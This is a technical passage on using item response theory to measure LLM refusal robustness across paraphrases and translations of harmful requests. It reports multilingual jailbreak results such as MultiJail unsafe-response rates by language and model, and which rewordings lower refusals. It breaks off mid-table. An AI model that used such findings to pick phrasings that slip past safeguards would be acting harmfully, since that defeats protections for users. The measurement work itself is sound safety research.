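The model includes a guessing parameter, c, because people who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick it anyway. On the upper level, each clone's parameters are drawn at random from its family's multivariate normal distribution (after a transformation that keeps c between 0 and 1). The distribution has a mean and a variance for each parameter, and covariances to allow for relationships between them, such as harder clones tending to discriminate better. Families can differ in all of these, so one family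 may consist of near-copies while another ranges from easy to hard. Glas and van der Linden checked the accuracy of their procedures in simulations based on questions from the Law School Admission Test.

Geerlings and colleagues point out that testers who know a family's distribution precisely enough don't need to try out new clones, because a new clone's parameters are another draw from that distribution. In a refusal test, testers could then predict responses to phrasings that nobody has sent yet.

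Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions*, fitted a model of this kind and introduced a way to summarise a family in one curve. The *family expected response function* is the probability that a person of ability θ correctly answers a randomly generated member of the family. To calculate it, we average the response curves of all the clones that the family could produce, weighted by how likely each clone is:

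F(θ) = ∫ P(correct | θ, ξ) p(ξ) dξ

Here ξ is the set of parameters for one clone, and p(ξ) is their distribution across the family. Drawing many clones from this distribution and averaging their curves approximates the integral. In a refusal test, F(θ) would be how often a language model with robustness θ refuses one request, averaged over the distribution of phrasings.

The family curve could save a lot of work. Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, suggest that it might be enough to calibrate each family rather than each question. Sommer and Arendasy report that simulations broadly support this if variation within families is low and analysts can model it adequately, which they say is not always the case. They find that using family curves biases the ability estimates slightly, but a few extra questions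 make up for it.

### A family model for refusals

The model proposed below combines the 2PL, the family distribution of Glas and van der Linden, and an interaction term related to one of De Boeck's models. No published study seems to have fitted it in full to paraphrases of harmful requests.

The starting point is the 2PL for language model m and request i:

P(refuse) = σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i))

To let the phrasings of a request differ in difficulty, we add a term for phrasing k:

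P(refuse) = σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i − e_ik))

The term e_ik is how much harder this phrasing is to refuse than the request's average phrasing. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s_i, the request's phrasing spread. The difficulty b_i is now the average difficulty over the phrasing distribution, rather than the difficulty of the one phrasing in the test. The canonical phrasing has its own e, which may be positive or negative.

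The model gives all phrasings of a request the same discrimination, and the puzzle data offer some support for this simplification. The model also leaves out the guessing parameter. That may be a mistake for some datasets, since a similar third parameter considerably improved Stewart and colleagues' predictions on HarmBench.

The last addition is the *model-by-phrasing interaction*:

P(refuse) = σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i − e_ik) + u_mik)

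The term u_mik is the part of a phrasing's effect that is specific to one language model. It has mean 0 and standard deviation ω, and it is positive when the model refuses the phrasing more readily than the model's robustness and the phrasing's difficulty would predict. Repeats share all the terms, so any difference between their labels comes from random sampling of the response or from the judge.

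If u = 0, the probability of refusal falls as e rises, whatever the value of θ. A more robust language model would then refuse every phrasing of a request more often, but the hardest phrasing would be the same for every model.

To see what u changes, take two language models with θ = 1 and a request with b = −1 and a = 1.5. A harder phrasing of the request has e = 0.5 and an easier one has e = −0.5. If u is 0, both models refuse the harder phrasing 90% of the time and the easier one 98% of the time. If u is instead +1.5 on the harder phrasing and −1.5 on the easier one for one of the models, that model's two refusal rates swap. Both models are still equally robust on average over these phrasings, but a search for the phrasing that one model refuses least often would find the wrong phrasing for the other.

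Something like this happens in practice. The same Chinese translations made GPT-4o-mini comply more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often, as the previous section described.

The relative sizes of s and ω determine how consistently a phrasing is hard across models. On the logit scale, the effects of phrasing on two models have correlation a²s²/(a²s² + ω²). With a = 1.5, s = 1 and ω = 1, this is about 0.69, so a phrasing that is unusually hard for one model would tend to be hard for another, with many exceptions.

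De Boeck's random item profile model is similar but more flexible. He used it to find questions that work differently for two groups of people, such as men and women. Each question has one difficulty per group, drawn as a pair, so two variances and a covariance summarise how the questions differ between the groups. A tester could treat language models as the groups, which would let some pairs, perhaps from the same developer, resemble each other more than others do. With ten language models, though, the tester would have to estimate 55 variances and covariances. A single ω describes the differences more crudely but needs far less data.

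The formula also treats the u terms as independent, which is probably wrong in two ways. The Chinese translations changed the compliance of some models across a whole set of requests, so u depends partly on the form of rewording. A language model may also be especially weak or strong on every phrasing of one request, for example because its developer trained it on similar requests. Both effects are easy to add as extra terms, one for each combination of model and form and one for each combination of model and request.

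The second of these additions has a counterpart in educational testing. Sommer and Arendasy warn against giving one person several clones of the same question, because the responses then depend on one another and bias the ability estimate. Language models don't remember earlier clones if each conversation starts afresh, which removes dependence due to memory. But a model's particular weakness on a request will show up in all 20 phrasings, and an analyst who ignored this would be too confident about θ.

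### A worked example

Suppose a language model has θ = 1, a request has b = −1, a = 1.5 and s = 1, and u is 0. The average phrasing has e = 0, so the model refuses it with probability σ(1.5 × 2) = σ(3), or 95%. A phrasing two spreads harder than average has e = 2, so the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. About 2% of phrasings are at least that hard.

The average refusal probability over the whole family is below 95%, because hard phrasings lower the probability by more than easy ones raise it. A phrasing one spread easier than average gets a refusal 99% of the time, which is 4 points higher, while a phrasing one spread harder gets one 82% of the time, which is 13 points lower.

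The exact average is an integral with no simple formula, but we can approximate it well because σ(x) is very close to Φ(cx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is about 0.588. The number inside σ has the distribution of μ + τZ across phrasings, where μ = a(θ − b), τ = a·s and Z is a standard normal variable. The exact average is therefore close to the average of Φ(c(μ + τZ)).

By definition, Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable W is less than y. If W is independent of Z, the average is the probability that W < cμ + cτZ, or equivalently that W − cτZ < cμ. The left-hand side is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + c²τ², so the probability is Φ(cμ/√(1 + c²τ²)). Changing Φ back into σ removes the c in the numerator. Since c² is about 0.346, we have

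F(θ) ≈ σ(a(θ − b)/√(1 + 0.346a²s²)).

In the example, the square root is √(1 + 0.346 × 2.25), or 1.33. Dividing 3 by 1.33 gives 2.25, and σ(2.25) is about 90%. Numerical integration gives 90.3%, so the approximation is accurate enough here. The table repeats the calculation for other values of θ.

| Robustness θ | Average phrasing (e = 0) | Phrasing two spreads harder (e = 2) | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|
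| −1 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 75% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 82% | 97% |

The family average rises more slowly with θ than the curve for the average phrasing does. Under the approximation, it is a 2PL curve with the same difficulty but a discrimination of a/√(1 + 0.346a²s²), which is 1.12 instead of 1.5. An analyst who draws a fresh phrasing for each language model and then fits a plain 2PL to the pooled labels will estimate something near 1.12, so the request will look less informative about robustness than any one of its phrasings is. As a grows, the apparent discrimination approaches a limit of 1.7/s.

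If every language model gets the same single phrasing, they all face the same e, which shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. Refusal tests usually work this way, so the phrasing spread distorts their difficulties but not their discriminations. The interaction u flattens the curve in both designs, because it differs between models even when the text is the same.

### What a test has to collect

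Software will usually return estimates for all these terms even if some of them can't be separated using the data. Which terms can be separated depends on how many language models, phrasings and repeats the test includes.

With one phrasing per request, only the sum of b and e can be estimated, because raising b by 0.5 and lowering e by 0.5 leaves every probability the same. Any difficulty published from a benchmark with one wording per request is therefore the difficulty of that wording. Such data contain no information about s either.

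With one repeat, u can't be separated from sampling noise. Suppose a group of equally robust models refuses a certain phrasing half the time. Each model might have a 50% chance of refusing it, or half the models might refuse it 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The two cases look the same with one label per model, but with two repeats, a model's labels would agree 50% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second.

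Repeats do not help if a language model always gives the same response to the same text, as some nearly do at temperature zero. The curve σ then describes differences between models and phrasings that the other terms do not explain, and there is no sampling noise to separate from u. A tester would then do better to drop u and use the queries to test more phrasings.

With only one language model, θ can't be separated from b, because only their difference affects the probability. The discrimination can't be estimated either, since it describes how refusal changes from less robust to more robust models. Nor can e be separated from u, because a phrasing that is hard for this model may or may not be hard for language models in general. A developer with one model can still measure how much its refusals vary between phrasings, which may be all the developer needs. To place the model on the θ scale,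 the developer would have to use difficulties and discriminations that others had estimated from many models.

| Language models | Phrasings per request | Repeats | What the data cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| many | one | one | b from e, u from sampling noise |
| many | one | several | b from e |
| many | several | one | u from sampling noise |
| one | several | several | θ from a and b, e from u |
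| many | several | several | nothing in the formula |

The last row also requires that different language models receive the same phrasings. If each model gets its own set, each phrasing is tested on only one model, and e and u again cannot be separated. Geerlings and colleagues similarly assume that more than one test-taker answers each generated examination question.

As with the plain 2PL, the analyst also has to fix the zero and the unit of the θ scale.

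Two terms that can be separated in principle may still be estimated imprecisely. Even if we could observe the difficulty of every phrasing exactly, a spread calculated from five phrasings would have a standard error of about 35% of its value, and one from 20 phrasings about 16%. Geerlings and colleagues had this problem with an intelligence test taken by 1,350 children, which had 11 families of only three questions each, so they assumed that the variation within families was the same for all of them. A refusal test with a handful of phrasings per request would probably need the same assumption, or would need to let each estimate of s_i draw on the others, as the estimates of phrasing difficulty do. Estimates of a and b are similarly imprecise when there are few language models.

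Such models can be fitted in Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics that Zorowitz and colleagues also used. Its documentation includes a 2PL in which the difficulty and the logarithm of the discrimination are correlated draws from one normal distribution. All the questions in that example form a single family, but the refusal model would need a distribution for each request and the extra term u.

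### What goes wrong if analysts ignore the variation

Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, simulated what happens when clones vary in difficulty but the analyst's model doesn't account for it. They compared four models under several kinds of variation. Neglecting the variation biased other parameters in specific and predictable ways that depended on the model. The choice of model was critical for conclusions about the questions but hardly affected the estimates of people's ability.

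The flattened discrimination in the worked example is one such bias. Ability should be less affected because the phrasing terms largely average out across requests. If a test has 100 requests with one random phrasing each and s = 1, the average of the 100 phrasing terms has a standard deviation of only 0.1. When all the language models receive the same phrasings, this small error shifts them all in the same direction.

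A tester who only wants to rank language models may therefore lose little by ignoring the phrasing spread, but one who is building an item bank or wants to predict refusal on new phrasings has to account for it.

However, Yan (2023) found a larger effect on ability estimates in *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items*. In her simulations, including the effects of surface features made these estimates more accurate, especially when difficulty varied relatively widely within families. So the reassurance about θ probably holds best when s is small, and nobody has established that s is small for refusals.

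Lathrop and Cheng also varied only the difficulty of clones, which is the same for every test-taker, whereas the interaction u varies between test-takers. If one language model is unusually weak against Chinese phrasings, its θ will depend on how many of the phrasings are in Chinese, and adding more requests won't average this away.

### A noisy administration or a separate item?

The request-family approach treats the request as a single test item and each phrasing as one administration of it, with some random error from the wording. The rival view treats each phrasing as a separate item and grouping by request as only a convenient way to organise the dataset. The two views differ largely over quantities that a test could estimate.

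One check is whether the phrasings differ in how often the model refuses them. If they don't, their measured refusal rates should differ only by sampling noise. For a request that a model refuses 90% of the time, a rate based on 50 independent repeats has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. In the worked example, the true rates of phrasings within one spread of the average run from 82% to 99%, and some phrasings are far below that, so 50 repeats of each would show the differences clearly. In *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, Sinharay and Johnson (2005) developed both rough and rigorous diagnostics for a similar check on exams, which meas
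 how far questions generated from one template behave as equivalents.

The other check is whether knowing the request helps predict the response to a new phrasing. The analyst hides every language model's labels for some phrasings and predicts them from the labels for other phrasings of the same request. If phrasings are separate items, these predictions should be no better than predictions from the average of all phrasings in the test. Zorowitz and colleagues similarly compared their models by how well each predicted items left out of the fit.

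The evidence would favour treating phrasings as noisy administrations of one item if their difficulties clustered tightly by request, their discriminations were about equal and u were small. It would favour separate items if discriminations differed, if difficulty varied as much among phrasings of a request as between requests, or if different phrasings were hard for different language models.

In the data described in the previous section, refusals depend on both the request and its wording. We can roughly estimate the correlation between the labels of two forms of the same request from how often a model fails on a single form and how often it fails on at least one of five. The estimate assumes that each model's failure rate varies from request to request, with a beta-binomial distribution. The correlation would be 0 if the request made no difference and 1 if the wording made none. It is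 about 0.5 for GPT-4o, 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This supports grouping phrasings by request but not treating them as interchangeable. The five forms included a full translation and an indirect question, and ordinary paraphrases in one language may well be more alike. But the calculation treats each language model separately, so part of the correlation could come from each model's own weaknesses on certain requests rather than from difficulty shared by all models.

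Phrasings might also cluster by form as much as by request, so that the Chinese version of a fraud request behaves more like the Chinese version of a weapons request than like its own English version. If so, a family defined by the request alone would be the wrong unit, and the item response model would have to include each phrasing's form as a known feature, as Zorowitz and colleagues did with the type of wrong answer.

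## What did such a model find for the same requests in ten languages?

In May 2026, a team at Stanford fitted a model closely related to the family model, using translations instead of paraphrases. The data had the layout the family model needs: many language models, several versions of each harmful request, and repeats of every version.

### The test

The requests came from MultiJail, a dataset that Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). It combines 15 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report with 300 from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses. Native speakers translated the 315 English prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, making 3,150 prompts across the ten languages.

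The Stanford team sent every prompt to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran nearly every model at four sampling settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration responded to each prompt ten times, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them on a five-point scale, which the team reduced to safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300 responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time.

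### The equation

In the notation used so far, the probability that model m responds safely to request i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(a_i(θ_m + δ_mL − b_i − γ_L − τ_iL)).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_m | the model's base robustness |
| δ_mL | how much more robust the model is in language L than in English; a negative value is a deficit |
| b_i | the request's difficulty |
| γ_L | how much harder the language makes every request to refuse |
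| τ_iL | the gap: how much harder this request is to refuse in this language, beyond what the other terms predict |
| a_i | the request's discrimination, the same in all languages |

The team set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so θ is in effect the model's robustness in English, and b is the difficulty of the English wording. Each model has only one θ for all kinds of harm, because a factor analysis had found one dominant dimension.

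Suppose θ = 1, b = −1 and a = 1.5. The model then refuses the English request with probability σ(3), or 95%. If the model has a deficit of 0.3 in Swahili and the language adds 0.2 to every difficulty, the probability falls to σ(2.25), or 90%. If this request also has a gap of 1 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(0.75), or 68%.

The gap τ is a case of *differential item functioning* (DIF), meaning that an item is harder for one group than another of equal overall robustness. Here the groups are languages, and the same models appear in every group.

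### Why the terms need anchors

If all 315 requests became harder to refuse by 0.5 in Thai, the fitted model could represent this shift through γ for Thai, or leave γ at zero and give every request a gap of 0.5. The predicted responses would be identical.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example in which five questions have shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 between two groups. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth question works the same way in both groups will get shifts of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, along with a spurious difference of 0.8 in the groups' average ability. The three questions with no real shift then look faulty, while the fifth, which has the largest, looks fine. No amount of data from those five questions would reveal the mistake.

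The usual remedy is to choose *anchor items*, which the analyst assumes have no gap. The Stanford team chose 40 requests that a standard DIF test had ranked as most stable across languages, and held their gaps near zero. Established selection procedures had not worked. One left no anchors once the team had excluded requests that nearly every model refused or nearly every model fulfilled. Without that exclusion, the anchors covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the estimates of γ and the average gap were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94 in absolute value.

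For the other 275 requests, the team used a *horseshoe prior*, a probability distribution that pulls most gaps towards zero but lets a few be very large. This prior assumes sparsity, meaning that most requests translate cleanly. As Wallin and Huang point out, a sparsity assumption can select the wrong scale if DIF is widespread, and it can't be justified from the responses alone.

Gaps between languages may not be rare. The median gap in the Stanford data was 0.46 in absolute size. At the average discrimination of 2.72, a gap of that size in the harmful direction would lower a refusal probability of 95% to 84%. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, also found gaps in tests of knowledge and arithmetic with about a hundred models. After setting aside the most stable quarter of questions as anchors, they found significant shifts relative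 to English in 48% of the remaining arithmetic questions and 32% of the remaining knowledge questions.

The Stanford team checked its anchors in simulations where it knew which requests had gaps. When half the requests had gaps, evenly split between those that made requests harder and those that made them easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the gaps made requests harder, 60% were bad, which is worse than picking anchors at random. When the gaps were drawn from the team's own estimates, of which 59% were in the harmful direction, 27% were bad. The team acknowledges that this last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the estimates depend on the anchors being tested.

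Anchors also can't separate a hard language from one in which all models are weak, because adding 0.3 to γ for Swahili and 0.3 to every model's δ in Swahili leaves the predicted responses unchanged. Only a further assumption, such as a prior centred on zero, can divide the effect between the two, so estimates of difficulty and of δ mean little on their own. In each of the nine languages, fewer than half of the 275 requests had a higher total difficulty than in English, which seems to suggest that translation makes requests easier to refuse, but the average δ was −0.26, which seems to suggest that models are less robust outside English. Comparisons between models within a language are safer, since γ is the same for all of them.

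### English was often the least safe language

Earlier work had led people to expect the opposite. When Deng and colleagues tested the same 315 requests in 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of them in English and to 14.9% on average in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.0% and 10.2%. The usual explanation is that developers had done most of their safety training in English.

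In the Stanford data, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. If all ten languages were equally safe, each would be the least safe for about six configurations. The raw rates of unsafe responses show the same pattern, so it does not depend on the anchors. When the team used each of the other nine languages in turn as the reference, English was least safe for 19 to 22 configurations.

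The reversal was clear in xAI's Grok models. Across 16 Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali responses. For the eight configurations that did not reason before responding, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Failure to understand the Bengali prompts does not appear to explain the difference, because removing responses that showed incomprehension and requests that the service had blocked changed the rates by less than a percentage point.

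The team has no explanation for the reversal. MultiJail's requests were originally written in English, so they may be most effective in English. But their origin is the same for every model, while the reversal differs by developer. The reversal also appeared in XSafety, another translated dataset. Developers may have set different targets for helpfulness and safety.

Models can still be less safe in less common languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports lower rates of safe responses in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. A lower rate of safe responses does not necessarily mean more harmful ones, because the benchmark counts refusals and ambiguous responses separately, and both were more common in Odia and Kannada.

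In the Stanford data, the ten repeats of a prompt also gave inconsistent results more often in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali than in other languages. A single response is therefore weaker evidence of a model's behaviour in Javanese than in Italian, even where the average rates are similar. Some of the inconsistency may come from grading, since the three judges also disagreed most often about Javanese.

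### What the gaps consist of

Poor translation explains very little of the overall variation in the gaps. Automated measures of translation quality had a rank correlation of about −0.10 with the gaps, which corresponds to 1% of the variance. Native speakers rated all the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, and their ratings had a correlation of only −0.01 with the gaps.

Translation errors matter much more among the largest gaps. The raters judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible, and six of these were severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps. In Bengali, for example, a request about stealing a car became one about warming up a car, so a model that answered it had not failed to refuse the original request.

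That single request accounts for seven of the nine largest gaps in the study, in seven different languages. Using English as the reference may be part of the reason. English has a gap of zero by definition, so anything peculiar to a request's English wording appears as a gap in all the other languages. When the team changed the reference language, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only a little over half their entries on average, though still far more than the three or four expected by chance.

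The same request also weakens one of the team's conclusions, that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft averaged 4.0, the highest of any category. Without the seven gaps from this request, the theft average would be about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination. The weapons average does not have this problem, but it is much lower, at 2.7.

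Culture may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers looked at 30 extreme gaps with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Language and harm category together explained only 8% of the variance in the gaps. Estimates from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.90, so the rest isn't just noise. Most gaps seem to be stable and specific to one request in one language, with no known cause.

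### Predicting responses left out of the fit

The team tested its statistical model by hiding some responses, fitting the equation to the rest, and predicting the hidden ones. It hid a random fifth of the responses, then all responses in one language at a time, then all responses from one developer's language models at a time. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

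| Predictor | Random fifth hidden | Language hidden | Developer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the model | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Average for the model in that language | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average for the request in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Equation without gaps | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full equation | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The figures are averages over the separate rounds of hiding. Pooling the rounds for the random fifth gives the team's headline figure of 0.940.

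Including the gaps raised the score on the random fifth from 0.887 to 0.939, which is good evidence that the interaction between request and language is real and worth modelling. The task was fairly easy, though, as it is in any test that hides scattered responses, and it was easier still here because other settings of the same model usually remained in the data.

When a whole language was hidden, the full equation still reached 0.875. The data don't show which requests will have gaps in an unseen language, so the gaps add nothing and the prediction rests on a, b and θ. Two of the simple averages fell to 0.500 only because they need data from the hidden language. The request's average over the other nine languages, perhaps adjusted for the model, would have been a fairer comparison, but the team did not include it. The result shows that difficulty carries over between languages, but not that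 item response theory is needed to use this for prediction.

When a developer's models were held out, a plain average for the request in that language scored 0.863, compared with 0.834 for the full equation. The average uses no information about the model being tested. The equation would need some responses from a new developer's models to place them on the θ scale before it could score them.

AUC depends only on how predictions rank, so predicted probabilities could score well even if they were all far too high. The team checked calibration separately and found that predicted and observed rates of safe responses had a correlation of 0.80 and typically differed by 14 percentage points, which is a large error for anyone who wants to use the predicted rates themselves.

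### From translations to paraphrases

The term τ carries over most directly and corresponds to the phrasing term e in the family model. The language terms γ and δ do not carry over, because paraphrases are interchangeable draws from a large population, whereas every request appears in the same ten named languages. Each model's deficit in Swahili can therefore be estimated from 315 requests. The seventh paraphrase of a fraud request has nothing in common with the seventh paraphrase of a weapons request, so they share no effect to estimate. Only named kinds of rewording, such as indirect questions, would need terms like γ and δ.

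Paraphrases are easier to model in one respect, because b in the family model is an average over phrasings. The model therefore doesn't need a reference wording or anchors to separate b from e. If the canonical phrasing is odd, it counts as one odd phrasing and doesn't produce gaps in all the others.

However, estimates for languages and paraphrases serve different purposes. A developer may well want to know the gap for a particular request in Swahili in order to repair it. The difficulty of one paraphrase is rarely of interest, since users will write others. The more useful estimate is the spread s, which predicts how unseen phrasings will behave. The horseshoe prior also allows for a few huge gaps, while the family model uses a normal distribution. If a few paraphrases turn out to be far more dangerous than the rest, the normal distribution will underestimate their danger.

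The assumption that each request has a single discrimination also needs testing. When Dhar and colleagues fitted the 2PL separately in each language, the difficulties had an average rank correlation of almost 0.5 between languages, but the discriminations only about 0.1. Noise can't explain most of this, because on the arithmetic questions, discriminations estimated from two halves of the models within one language had a correlation of 0.61. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (Lior, Frostig and colleagues, 2026) splits discrimination into a part for content and a part for language. With 25 models and 29 languages, its method had 11–16% lower log-loss on unseen answers than the best method based on plain accuracy, although the split was only one of several additions. Paraphrases in one language probably differ less in discrimination than translations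 do, but nobody has checked this for refusals.

The Stanford equation also has no term like u, the model-by-phrasing interaction. It can represent a model that is weak in Swahili and a request that is hard in Swahili, but not a model that is especially weak on that request in Swahili. Ten repeats per prompt would have been enough to look for this interaction.

The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so they are not independent test-takers. Changing the sampling settings moved a model's θ by 0.04 on average, whereas different models with nearly the same overall rate of unsafe responses differed by 0.47. The settings therefore act more like extra repeats than extra models. There may be fewer than 16 independent models, since the list includes preview and final versions of the same Gemini models. When the team refitted the equation with one configuration per model, the ranking hardly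 changed, and 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. That proportion is almost the same as 22 of 61, but much less certain. If the models are treated as a random sample, its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 61%, compared with 25% to 49% if all 61 configurations are counted separately.

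## Is a model's tendency to refuse one trait or several?

The 2PL gives each language model one θ. If the tendency to refuse is several traits, that θ is a mixture of them, and the ranking of models can depend on which requests the tester included.

Suppose model A has a robustness of 1.5 on fraud and 0 on weapons, while model B has 0.5 on fraud and 1 on weapons. On a test with equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests, both models average 0.75. If four-fifths of the requests are about fraud, A averages 1.2 and B averages 0.6, so A looks safer. If four-fifths are about weapons, A averages 0.3 and B averages 0.9, so B looks safer. A fitted θ would differ somewhat from these averages, because requests with higher discrimination count for more, but the ranking would still depend on the mix of requests.

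No set of requests will measure exactly one trait, but a single θ is still a useful summary if one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. Researchers check this with factor analysis or multidimensional IRT.

### How to count traits

Factor analysis starts with the correlation between each pair of requests, or each pair of whole tests, which measures how far models that do well on one also do well on the other. The eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second, one dimension accounts for much more of the variation than any other.

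A first eigenvalue much larger than the second can mean that a model's tendency to refuse is one trait or several correlated traits. If half the requests in a long test depend on one trait, the other half depend equally strongly on another, and the two traits have correlation r across models, then the first eigenvalue is about (1 + r)/(1 − r) times the second. This ratio is 1 when the traits are uncorrelated and 9 when their correlation is 0.8.

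Multidimensional IRT approaches the question through prediction. Each language model gets several θs, and the 2PL becomes

P(refuse) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where each a is how strongly the request depends on that trait, and d is higher for requests that are easier to refuse. In an *exploratory* model, the fitting procedure can link any request to any trait. In a *confirmatory* model, researchers decide in advance which requests belong to which trait. If extra traits improve the predictions of hidden responses, one θ was too few.

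*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes this *compensatory* form, in which a high θ₁ makes up for a low θ₂, from a *noncompensatory* form, which multiplies a separate probability for each trait. The noncompensatory form might suit a harmful request inside a long story, where a model has to both detect the harm and decline the request. A model that detects the harm half the time can't refuse because of the harm more than half the time, however strong its tendency to refuse. The two studies below that fitted multidimensional models to refusals both used the compensatory form.

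### One dominant dimension in ten languages

The ten-language study from the previous section, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used a single θ provided that the first eigenvalue was more than three times the second. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail. On XSafety, the other translated dataset, it was 3.31, which the team calls borderline.

The team also checked for traits specific to one kind of harm. If there were a separate fraud trait, a model that did better than its θ predicted on one fraud request would tend to do so on others. The average correlation between such deviations was 0.027 for requests in the same harm category and 0.004 for those in different categories, both below the usual threshold for concern of 0.2.

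Another of the team's results is harder to reconcile with a single trait. If refusal were one trait, we would expect the 18 harm categories to fall in mostly the same order of difficulty for every configuration. But Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.465. The average rate of safe responses ranged only from 87% to 98% across categories, so small differences could change the order, but particular models may also have particular weaknesses.

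The pool of models may also have made the evidence for one dimension look stronger. The eight non-reasoning Grok configurations had a mean θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole pool. A few models that fail more often on everything can produce a large first eigenvalue.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues also cite research which found that a single direction in a language model's internal representation controls refusal. This is weaker support than it seems, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several such directions. Even if every model had a single internal mechanism for refusing, models could still differ in which requests trigger it, and factor analysis measures those differences.

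### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Besides five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that sound risky), TruthfulQA (truthful answering) and Health-ORSC (health-related requests). They estimated a separate θ for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight θs of the 134 models with complete scores.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in these θs, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor solution passed a conventional threshold for acceptable fit.

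| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation between θs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | 0.89 (HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and 0.01 with truthfulness. The five benchmarks meant to measure refusal of harmful requests are spread over all three factors, so two tests of "refusal" can rank models quite differently. But AHB, which tests whether models stay safe when the style of a request changes, falls on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which is mildly encouraging for a θ meant to cover many phrasings.

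The contextual-harm factor may partly be an artefact of grading. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by searching responses for particular strings, so a model that words its refusals unusually would score badly on both, however it handles contextual harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some reason to take this possibility seriously in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They collected 13 open models' responses to prompts from five benchmarks, then graded each set of responses with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099), although this was true of only 8 of the 13 models.

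Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the only robust conclusion about the number of dimensions. When they fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the responses, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for unseen models. A third improved them less than half as much, and a fourth made little difference. Two dimensions also scored best on one criterion that penalises complexity.

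Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether refusing each kind of harm is a separate trait. If refusing fraud requests is its own trait, a benchmark's ranking of models on fraud should match other benchmarks' fraud rankings more closely than the same benchmark's rankings on other harms. This happened in four of the ten harm categories, including fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. A category such as privacy may have failed the test because the benchmarks define it differently, or because models that refuse one kind of harm also refuse the others, as the ten-language study found.

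"Safety" in a broader sense may have even less structure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on several tests of AI agents, which act through software tools. It used parallel analysis, a standard method that keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than random data would produce, and found none to keep. With only 18 models, though, a moderate common factor would be hard to detect.

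### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues asked whether even a single refusal benchmark measures one trait. They used the published scores of 81 models on 398 HarmBench requests. Of these requests, 199 are *standard* (they ask directly for something harmful), 99 are *contextual* (they come with a longer scenario), and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

The table shows how well different item response models predicted hidden responses. The last column converts log-loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each item response model gave to the actual responses. The Rasch model is a 2PL in which all requests have the same discrimination.

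| Item response model | Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
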